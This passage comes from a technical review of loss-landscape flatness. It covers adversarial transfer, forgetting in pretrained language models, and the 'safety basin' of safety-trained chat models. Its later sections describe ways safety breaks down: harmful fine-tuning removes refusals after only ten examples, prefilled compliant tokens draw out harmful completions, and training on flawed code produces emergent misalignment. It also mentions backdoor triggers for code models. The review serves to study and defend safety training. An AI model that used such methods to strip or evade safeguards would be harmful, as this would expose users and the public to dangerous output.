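Transfer was best at a SAM radius of 0.3, six times the usual default, though that radius could make the surrogate less accurate. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet reached 69.8% accuracy with ordinary training, 70.3% with SAM at the default radius and 67.9% at the larger one. So the surrogate's generalization can't explain the gain in transfer. Regularization in general can't explain it either, because stronger weight decay made transfer worse.

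SAM may still work by some route other than flatness, as it seems to for generalization. Mild adversarial training did about as well as SAM on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. However, surrogates that are more resistant to attack don't always produce examples that transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their resistance and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations between resistance and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, which for about ten networks is compatible with chance.

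Gubri and colleagues also combined SAM-trained surrogates with RAP, which seeks flat regions of input space. These are the average success rates on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary surrogate | SAM surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% |

RAP adds 8.4 points with the ordinary surrogate and 7.4 with the SAM surrogate, so each technique helps almost as much when combined with the other as it does alone. This is good evidence that the two kinds of flatness aren't the same, and the surrogate's training mattered far more than RAP in this experiment. The two kinds could still be related. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* proposes a theoretical link between a smooth surrogate and flat regions of input space.

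*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) extends the weight-space idea to models that process computer code. It trains surrogates with SAM to find backdoor triggers that still work when the victim model's training data differs from the surrogate's. The rationale is that flat minima capture patterns common to most code rather than one dataset's style.

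### A bound with a term for the target

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supplied a theory for flatness in input space. They used a PAC-Bayes argument in which the adversarial example replaces the weights and a set of surrogates replaces the training data. The usual argument would cover only targets drawn from the same distribution as the surrogates. A vision transformer isn't a random draw from a collection of ResNets, so the bound needs an extra term. In its simplest form, with high probability,

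target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling error

Risk is the attack's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it always works. The four terms on the right mean the following:

- Surrogate risk is the attack's average loss on the surrogates the attacker has.
- Sharpness is the largest rise in that loss when the altered image moves a short distance.
- Discrepancy is the largest gap between average loss on targets and on surrogates, over all altered images that work well on the surrogates.
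- Sampling error allows for the limited number of surrogates, and shrinks as the attacker adds more.

The bound explains how flatness could help, but it guarantees little in practice. The attacker can't compute the discrepancy without the target, and the sampling error grows with the number of values in the image. For 200 surrogates and a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, the error is about 15 if the radius used to measure sharpness equals the limit on the alteration, so the bound would rule out nothing because a risk can't exceed 1.

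Ge and colleagues' results show that low surrogate risk isn't enough for an attack to transfer well. Every attack they compared fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, at least 99.9% of the time, but success on Inception-v4 ranged from 51.0% to 90.6%.

To test the sharpness and discrepancy terms, Zheng and colleagues attacked 31 ImageNet classifiers. They used 200 surrogates, all snapshots from fine-tuning five networks. These included convolutional networks and transformers, with and without adversarial training. In one experiment they removed the search for flatness. In another they removed all surrogates of one type and measured the attack's success on targets of that type.

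| Target type | Full attack | No search for flatness | No surrogates of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal training | 80.2% | 77.7% | 47.8% |
| Transformer-like, normal training | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Transformer-like, adversarial training | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

Across all 31 targets, removing the search for flatness lowered average success only from 46.1% to 43.6%. In three combinations with other techniques, removing it lowered success by 1.1 to 2.2 points. The search mattered most for normally trained transformers, where removing it lowered success nearly as much as removing the matching surrogates did. For normally trained convolutional networks, the matching surrogates mattered far more than the search. Removing only half of the surrogates of a type made little difference, so having fewer surrogates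 doesn't explain the effect of removing all the matching ones.

The same study suggests that Ge and colleagues' large gains depend on the setting. With five pretrained surrogates and a limit on pixel changes a quarter as large, PGN averaged 34.5% across the 31 targets, compared with 30.1% for the momentum attack. Fan and colleagues' attack averaged 28.2% and RAP 25.4%, both below the momentum attack. An attack that transforms different parts of the image at random, without seeking flatness, reached 45.1%. Against adversarially trained targets, PGN and the momentum attack were practically equal.

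### From transfer to persistence

Persistence and transfer both concern whether an input keeps its effect when the network changes. However, directional curvature describes the damage from a small fine-tuning update, and no such update connects a surrogate model to its target, because the two usually come from separate training runs and often have different architectures. An attacker can also choose an input that lies in a flat region, whereas a developer who wants refusals to persist must make them work for inputs that other people choose.

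Gubri and colleagues studied flatness in weight space, but they didn't test persistence either. They measured the surrogate's sharpness on its ordinary training loss, then attacked other networks with adversarial examples made on the surrogate. To test persistence, they would have had to fine-tune the surrogate and check whether the same examples still fooled it.

In that case, input flatness could matter too. If fine-tuning changes the first layer's weights from W to W + A, and W is invertible, the effect on an input x is the same as moving the input by W⁻¹Ax. A flat region of input space therefore offers some protection, but the equivalent move can be large. In the earlier network with one weight of 0.1 and an input of 10, raising the weight by 0.01 has the same effect as raising the input by 1, and either change adds 0.005 to the loss if the network fit perfectly before. The flat region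 around the input would need to be a hundred times as wide as the weight change. Fine-tuning also changes later layers, which this equivalence doesn't cover.

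## Pretraining experiments: does a flatter base model forget less?

The most direct way to test whether flatness protects what a model has learned is to pretrain the same model in several ways, fine-tune each resulting base model on the same data, and measure how much it forgets. Several groups have done this with language models, usually measuring forgetting as the rise in loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning or the drop in scores on general benchmarks.

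### Longer pretraining, more forgetting

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an openly published model with about a billion weights. The model's developers had released these copies from many points in pretraining. Springer and colleagues trained them on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant, and chose the best learning rate for each copy.

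The base model kept improving through 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It scored roughly the same as a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens, so on these tests, fine-tuning erased the gains from the second half of pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When they trained the copies to handle images instead, more pretraining kept raising scores on the image tasks but also increased forgetting.

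OLMo-7B, also pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, showed no such decline, but that may be too few tokens for a decline to appear in a model of its size. The 1B model declined beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would start at about 17.5 trillion tokens for a 7B model.

The OLMo-1B copies came from one run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later copies had seen more tokens but also had a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this decay makes the base model sharper, which worsens forgetting. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

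They then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise degraded its performance. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering showed the same pattern. Longer pretraining therefore helps the fine-tuned model only if it improves the base model more than it increases the damage from changing the weights. For example, if extra pretraining lowers the base loss from 3.5 to 3.4 but increases the damage from 0.1 to 0.3, the fine-tuned model's loss rises from 3.6 to 3.7. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

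These results suggest that a base model's loss doesn't fully predict how it will behave after fine-tuning. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had already found that models with equal pretraining loss can differ in how well they transfer to new tasks, and that the flatter models transferred better. But better transfer doesn't imply less forgetting, and a correlation doesn't show that making a model flatter would help.

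### Training for flatness

To test this, Watts and colleagues compared three ways of making a base model flatter: SAM, a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter annealing phase, the period at the end of training when the learning rate is lowered. Their baseline was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The comparison covered more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

Most of the models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and were trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The researchers tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, a choice that favored AdamW. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets: StarCoder (computer code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (music).

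A model fine-tuned with a tiny learning rate forgets little because it learns little. To account for this, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and recorded the loss on both the new data and the old. They could then compare how much two models had forgotten after learning the new task equally well.

SAM models forgot less than AdamW models across all three sizes and all five datasets. For the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, training on StarCoder raised web-text loss by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, an 80% reduction. SAM helped least on Tülu-3, perhaps because its text is closest to the pretraining web text. SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew with the number of pretraining tokens, mainly because the AdamW models became more fragile.

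Some of this growing fragility may come from the learning rate instead of the extra tokens. The tuned learning rate for the 60-million-weight models fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, and Watts and colleagues found in their own experiments that lower peak rates increase forgetting. This doesn't affect the comparison between SAM and AdamW, because both optimizers used the same rate at each token budget.

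SAM often trains more slowly, so it might help only by acting like early stopping. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing base models with the same pretraining loss. For each model, they recorded the lowest web-text loss among the fine-tuning runs that had learned the new task to a set standard, and SAM models still had lower loss. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, AdamW models began to do worse after fine-tuning once their base loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

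Controlling for loss should, if anything, favor AdamW. A SAM model generally needs at least as many tokens as an AdamW model to reach the same loss, and more tokens tend to make a model more fragile.

Models pretrained with SAM also forgot less than models pretrained with AdamW when fine-tuning included elastic weight consolidation, a defense against forgetting. This method penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which discourages changes to the weights that matter for the old task.

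### Learning rates and annealing

Because of the edge of stability, a higher peak learning rate should also give a flatter model. Watts and colleagues tried five peak rates for the 60-million-weight model. The base loss was lowest at 0.0003, but the model forgot least at 0.003, the highest rate they tried.

Annealing showed the same conflict between the best settings for the base model and the best settings for the fine-tuned one. The base loss was lowest when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest with the shortest annealing period tested, 5%. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding about learning-rate decay.

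Because much of the fragility seems to develop during annealing, the last 10% of training, Watts and colleagues also tried using SAM only in that phase. This kept much of the benefit of using SAM throughout.

The learning-rate results matter because they don't depend on SAM. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM often makes language models worse, even with twice the compute. In its analysis, SAM acts on these models mainly by regularizing the logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities, and does little to improve the geometry of the function itself. A SAM model might therefore look flat, and have lower loss on its mistakes, because it is less confident. Changing the learning rate also alters many things, but it lowers curvature in a different way, and it too reduced forgetting.

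### Does lower curvature explain the benefit?

Watts and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism on their 60-million-weight models. After fine-tuning on StarCoder at one standard learning rate, they measured the curvature of the web-text loss along the fine-tuning update. This curvature rose as pretraining went on, but with SAM it rose more slowly and was lower at every token budget. It also fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate increased.

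This was not guaranteed, since SAM used only the pretraining loss and nothing in the algorithm refers to computer code.

The evidence is weaker on how much of the benefit comes from lower curvature, because forgetting also depends on how far the update moves the weights. Watts and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to lower curvature rather than shorter updates, but lower curvature doesn't by itself rule out that the updates were also shorter.

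The second-order formula also overestimated the damage more for AdamW models than for SAM models, so it tends to exaggerate how much SAM helps. SAM's advantage was largest after long pretraining, where the formula is least reliable. SAM lowers a rough upper bound on forgetting, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that this is why actual forgetting fell. Direct measurements of loss after fine-tuning are better evidence that SAM reduces forgetting.

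### Quantization as a test of flatness

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Quantization is therefore an almost literal test of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original argument that weights at a flat minimum tolerate rounding.

If the allowed values are a distance s apart, the typical rounding error is s/√12. If the errors in different weights are independent, the second-order formula gives an average added loss of about s² tr(H)/24. Quantization therefore tests average-case sharpness more than the curvature along a fine-tuning update.

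Watts and colleagues found that SAM reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization in the 60-million-weight models at every token budget. After 24 billion tokens of training, quantization raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At the largest budgets, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM. Higher learning rates and shorter annealing also reduced the damage, and all three methods made the models less sensitive to Gaussian noise.

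Another possible reason, besides flatness, is that the training method produces fewer outsized weights. This would reduce rounding errors because the spacing s usually depends on the largest weights in a block. The noise results help separate the two explanations because Watts and colleagues scaled the noise to the overall size of each layer's weights, which a few outliers affect much less than they affect s.

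### A test with a billion weights

Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued pretraining it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Both runs followed the developers' original annealing recipe. The two base models scored almost the same, averaging 43.2 and 42.9 on ten general benchmarks.

They fine-tuned both models and compared them at matched fine-tuning loss. SAM reduced forgetting, measured as the drop in the benchmark average, by 31% on MetaMath, 22% on StackMathQA and 35% on Tülu-3. They measured both models' drops from AdamW's starting score of 43.2, so SAM's slightly lower starting score made its forgetting look larger.

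Watts and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the fourth dataset, MusicPile. In their results section, they count it among four datasets on which SAM helped, but in their conclusion they call it the exception, where SAM did not reduce forgetting. The appendix plots the trade-off but gives no number for the reduction. Since they report a percentage for each of the other datasets and call MusicPile an exception, the safer reading is that SAM had no clear benefit there. This is surprising because MusicPile was one of the datasets on which SAM helped the small models most.

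The result for 4-bit quantization also needs a closer look. Watts and colleagues report that SAM reduced the loss of benchmark performance by 40%, but most of the difference comes from GSM8K:

| | AdamW, before | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, before | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

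Quantization lowered the AdamW model's GSM8K score by 22.4 points and the SAM model's by 7.3. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drops were 2.3 and 1.8 points. Small errors in the weights may have done so much more harm on GSM8K because its problems take several steps to solve, and one mistake can ruin the answer. Each optimizer had only one continued pretraining run, so it's hard to know how large the gap between the two models would be in a repeat.

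The benchmark scores do partly address Singh and colleagues' concern about confidence. Dividing all of a model's logits by the same number makes it less confident but leaves its top answer unchanged. SAM preserved correct answers as well as lower losses, so a simple reduction in confidence can't fully explain its effect.

### Adding noise during pretraining

At every step, SAM searches for a nearby point where the loss is high. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tried a simpler method, the Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO). At each step, GO adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This minimizes the average loss over noisy copies of the model, so for small noise GO directly penalizes the trace of the Hessian. It needs half as many backpropagations as SAM.

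They pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, using noise of 0.01 in each weight, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. After 300,000 steps of pretraining, GO's loss on web text was slightly worse than AdamW's, at 2.97 against 2.94. Fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.40 with GO, to 3.37, and by 0.55 with AdamW, to 3.49. The GO model learned the new data at nearly the same rate, so its smaller rise wasn't simply a result of learning less.

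In a shorter, 40,000-step experiment, Chen and colleagues compared GO with AdamW, SAM and continuous dropout, which adds noise to a network's activations instead of its weights. They argue that benign fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and noise isn't. They also describe a strict correspondence between resisting noise and resisting forgetting, but their results don't support either claim as stated.

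The table shows how much the web-text loss rose when noise of 0.02 was added to each weight, and how much it rose after fine-tuning on code moved the weights a short or a longer distance. Distance is the root-mean-square change per weight.

| Pretraining method | Noise, 0.02 | Fine-tuning on code, 0.00005 | Fine-tuning on code, 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.63 | 0.54 | 3.95 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 4.18 |
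| SAM, ρ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.26 | 6.65 |
| Dropout, 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 3.09 |
| GO | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Dropout at 0.1 made the model much less sensitive to noise than AdamW did, but the model forgot more than twice as much at the short distance. The model trained with dropout at 0.4 resisted noise as well as the GO model but forgot about five times as much at the longer distance. The model trained with SAM at the larger radius was three times as sensitive to noise as the GO model but forgot no more at either distance shown. The GO model did better when fine-tuning moved the weights even farther. Fine-tuning on mathematics or other web text gave similar results.

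For the AdamW model, fine-tuning on code did nearly as much damage as random noise almost 400 times the size of the fine-tuning update. If the second-order formula held, the curvature along that update would be over 100,000 times the average. The formula is unlikely to be accurate for changes this damaging, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. At least in this small model, fine-tuning updates follow directions with much higher curvature than random ones.

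Average-case sharpness can still be useful. GO flattened the landscape for random noise and also reduced forgetting, so training for that kind of flatness can also reduce curvature along the update. But the dropout results show that it doesn't always do so, and a model's response to random noise isn't a reliable substitute for measuring that curvature.

### Do basins widen or narrow during pretraining?

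Chen and colleagues plotted the loss landscape at successive points in their GPT-2 pretraining and found that the basin, the region in which the model performs about equally well, gradually widened. They suggest that continuing to pretrain after the loss has nearly stopped improving might therefore make a model more resistant to forgetting. Springer and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with both noise and fine-tuning.

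Chen and colleagues score models differently from Springer and colleagues, but this probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Chen and colleagues mostly count each answer as right or wrong, while Springer and colleagues use a smooth measure based on the model's probabilities. If noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.6, the loss on that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.51, but the model still gives the correct answer, so a score of 0 or 1 doesn't change. Longer training could therefore make a model's answers more stable while making its probabilities more fragile. However, the widening appeared in the GPT-2 experiments, where Chen and colleagues otherwise report the ordinary loss.

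The size of the noise doesn't explain it either. If weights grow during training, fixed-size noise becomes smaller relative to them, which can make the basin seem to widen. But Springer and colleagues also used fixed-size noise and saw sensitivity increase. Watts and colleagues saw the same increase with noise scaled to the current weights. Learning-rate decay also fails to explain it, because Rofin and colleagues found that decay makes models sharper, which would narrow the basin late in a run.

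Training length is a better candidate, because basins might widen early in training and narrow later. Chen and colleagues' standard GPT-2 run used about 160 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues trained 30-million-weight models on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight, and Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-weight models on 200 to 3,200. If the plot comes from the standard run, it ends roughly where the other two experiments begin.

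The definition of width could also matter. Springer and colleagues found that a noisy model's loss at first falls with more pretraining, because the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows. Someone who looked only at this loss would conclude that the model was becoming more robust, even though noise was adding more to the loss. Chen and colleagues usually rescale each curve in a landscape to run from 0 to 1, which can have a similar effect. If the loss is 6 at the center and 10 at its highest, a rise of 1 covers 25% of the range. If the loss at the center falls to 3, the same rise covers only 14%, so the basin looks flatter.

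For models with long pretraining, the evidence favors Springer and colleagues. Like Watts and colleagues, they fine-tuned models from many points in pretraining and measured the forgetting. Chen and colleagues instead inferred the benefit of longer pretraining from the shape of the loss landscape. The Springer and Watts teams share several members, but Rofin and colleagues' separate work on learning-rate decay also links a sharper base model to more forgetting.

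### General ability and safety

These experiments all measure how well a model keeps its general ability, not whether it keeps refusing harmful requests. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on a dataset that is partly about harmlessness, but they tested the resulting model on instruction following and general benchmarks.

Developers add most safety behaviors after pretraining, so a base model has few to lose. Flattening the web-text loss should help preserve what the model learned from web text, which can include dangerous knowledge as well as useful skills. It might also make later safety training more durable, but the loss landscape of the new safety behavior could still be sharp. A researcher could test this with fairly little compute by giving Watts and colleagues' two OLMo-2-1B models the same safety training, fine-tuning both on the same harmless data and comparing how often they still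 refuse harmful requests.

Another gap is that these studies used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Watts and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, preference optimization and adapters such as LoRA to future work. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. Its updates may differ from those of supervised fine-tuning in length and direction, both of which affect forgetting.

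## Measurements on released, safety-trained language models

Released chat models have already had safety training, so researchers can map the landscape of their refusals. They choose a direction in weight space and move the weights along it in small steps. At each step, they give the altered model the same harmful requests and count its refusals. Plotting the counts gives a curve for one direction or a surface for two. A model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion independent directions, so any such plot shows only a tiny part of the landscape.

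### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped the safety landscapes of Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They drew random directions in weight space and scaled each direction's component in a layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changes every layer by 10%. They tested the models on 80 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

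All four models kept refusing at about their usual rate up to some distance, then abruptly stopped. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the safety basin. Just outside it, a model can be unsafe but otherwise competent. At a step of −0.25, Llama-2 solved an arithmetic problem correctly and also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At ±0.5 it produced gibberish, which the phrase test counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Attack success in the outermost part of the landscape therefore reflects incoherent output more than harmful answers.

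The VISAGE score compares models by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate over steps between −0.5 and 0.5 in three random directions in weight space. A higher score means that models with nearby weights are safer. The formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so taken literally it measures the depth of the safe basin, not its width. A model that refuses every attack at steps up to 0.1 and none beyond would score 100, the same as one that refuses every attack up to 0.4.

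The score depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, cut the score of an earlier Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, often failed after small random changes to the weights, so a jailbreak that works on one model may not work on another with slightly different weights.

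### Does the score predict damage from fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the four models on harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

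The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but with only two models, a random score would rank them correctly half the time. Ten examples were also enough to break both models' safety almost completely.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 safe examples mixed with the 100 harmful ones, it still refused nearly every harmful request. They conclude that safety survives as long as fine-tuning keeps the model inside the basin. This is true by definition, since the basin is the region where the model still refuses.

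Results from another group conflict with the VISAGE ranking, which placed Llama-3 as the safest of the four models. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful. Afterwards, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious instructions and Llama-3 to 73.6%. The two groups used different training setups, but this gap is much larger than the four-point gap that supported the score, and it is in the opposite direction.

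### Random, worst-case and actual directions

Chen and colleagues, whose pretraining method adds noise to the weights, also mapped the landscapes of the released models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench), and scored each answer as right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues found basins for all four abilities along random directions. Peng and colleagues had found one only for safety, while scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring, because measures based on probabilities give a smooth landscape. If they are right, the basin shape isn't unique to safety.

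For Qwen2.5-7B, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. They sampled random directions, counted how many left the score unchanged, and calculated a lower confidence limit for the true share. The 0.01 is probably a mistake for 0.001, because in the raw scores for the same model, safety stays perfect only up to 0.001 and coding has fallen to zero by 0.006. The appendix also gives 0.03 for a noise level that the main text gives as 0.003. Whether the correct level is 0.01 or 0.001, the result covers only random directions.

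To measure the worst case, the researchers used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. In every model, all four abilities were gone by the first step plotted. The landscape is very steep in that direction, though the plot doesn't show how close to the original model the steep part begins.

They then drew the landscape of Qwen2.5-7B along three actual fine-tuning updates:

- Along the update that produced Qwen's official long-context version, it looked much like the landscape along random directions. Chen and colleagues call this benign fine-tuning because the data resembled the original training data.
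- After one epoch on the Alpaca instructions, the basin along the update was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- After ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, refusals collapsed quickly along the update, while the other three abilities stayed intact.

The paper's argument that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise therefore depends on an unusually narrow definition of benign. The paper acknowledges that other researchers usually count Alpaca as benign too.

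Another comparison used code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code than along the gradient from secure code, but the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both. So a single update can lie in a flat direction for one behavior and a sharp direction for another, much as in the earlier example with two weights.

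### Predictions that nobody checked

Mistral's safety basin was much smaller than Llama's or Qwen's, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may therefore damage Mistral's safety more easily. This prediction remains untested. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning plots all use Qwen, Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune their Mistral model, and Yang and colleagues did not include one.

Chen and colleagues also found that basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely had one, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice the size of the 7B model's. They infer that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning, but again they did not test this by fine-tuning models of different sizes.

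Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) incidentally provide data for a small test in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on a mix of mathematics problems and harmful examples, and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.47 | 1.99 | 0.52 |
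| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.30 | 1.96 | 0.66 |

The largest model remained the safest, but it had also started out the safest, and its score rose the most. A wider basin along random directions did not appear to reduce the damage, though three models are too few to be conclusive.

### Flat floors and right-or-wrong scoring

A test with only two outcomes can make a curved landscape look flat. Suppose a model's preference for refusing over complying is m at its original weights and falls to m − ½hα² after a step of size α, where h is the curvature. If the model refuses whenever this preference is positive, its score stays perfect until α reaches √(2m/h), then drops to zero, even though the preference itself declines smoothly.

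The width of such a basin depends on both the curvature h and the starting preference for refusing, m. At the same curvature, a model with four times the starting preference has a basin twice as wide. A wide basin can therefore result from a flat landscape, a strong starting preference, or both.

To answer this objection, Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database. They always took the most likely next token, so only the noise could change the answer. The copies all refused, but in different words, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead. The researchers conclude that the basin is more than a region where the most likely tokens stay the same.

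The reply rules out the simplest version of the objection. But many different sentences count as refusals, so a threshold on the model's overall tendency to refuse would produce the same flat floor. Right-or-wrong scores are still useful because users care whether a model refuses, but they can't distinguish a model at the center of the basin from one near the edge.

### Displaced or erased?

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared loss landscapes before and after fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B, they plotted the loss on harmful and general text over a 20 by 20 grid. They set the grid's directions by multiplying each component of the loss gradient by a random factor, instead of using random directions. They then calculated the curvature at every grid point and measured the structural difference between the two models as 1 −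 |r|, where r is the correlation between their curvature maps.

The difference was only 1.46% for harmful text, compared with 20.37% for general text. With LoRA fine-tuning, it was 12.79% for harmful text and 71.98% for general text. Bach and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning pushes safety behavior into less influential parts of weight space rather than erasing it.

The measure misses too many changes to support that conclusion. A correlation ignores overall scale, so it would not detect a landscape becoming half as curved everywhere. The formula also drops the sign of r, so it would not detect every hill turning into a valley. The loss may not capture refusals well either. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and the harmful texts came from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. A model could stop refusing a request and still predict the request's wording equally well.

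This seems to be roughly what happened. In the same study, LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from zero to over 20% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. The loss landscape on harmful text can evidently keep much the same shape while many refusals disappear.

Refusals return easily, which is better evidence for displacement. Bach and colleagues raised the loss on harmful examples while using curvature to protect the newly learned task, and harmful responses fell to 3.0%, 1.5% and 0%. Zhang et al. (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that a single safety example fully restores safety after harmful fine-tuning, regardless of model size.

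Fast recovery could also mean that refusing is easy to learn. Giving the same example to a base model that never had safety training would help distinguish between these explanations, because under displacement the base model should need more examples.

The recovery also looks less complete under attack. When Bach and colleagues started each answer with the first few tokens of a compliant reply, Llama-3.1-8B completed it harmfully 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.4% after it and 63.0% after the repair. By this test, the repair restored about half of the lost resistance.

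### A narrow basin

Yang and colleagues describe the safety basin as narrow. They measured how far the weights could move in each of two directions before safety fell below a threshold. The alignment direction runs from the base model's weights to the safety-trained model's. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. The last row of the table gives the rate of unsafe answers after the news-classification training described earlier.

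| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, alignment direction | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Tolerance, harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | 17.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement in the alignment direction as in the harmful one. This is good evidence that the basin's width varies greatly by direction. But tolerance in the harmful direction didn't predict which model would lose the most safety, since Qwen had the most tolerance and lost the most safety.

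Yang and colleagues go further and treat every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous. Their evidence is that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But in a space of 7 billion dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to each other. The typical cosine of two random directions is about 0.00001, according to a formula that Peng and colleagues cite. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the alignment direction too. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found wide basins in random directions, so the basin is narrow in the harmful direction but not in most perpendicular ones.

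The defense built on this idea penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. Across four tasks, it cut unsafe answers from 35.5% to 6.9% without reducing accuracy. Some of the benefit may come from keeping the model closer to its starting point. Anchoring the penalty to a random direction instead would show how much the alignment direction itself contributes.

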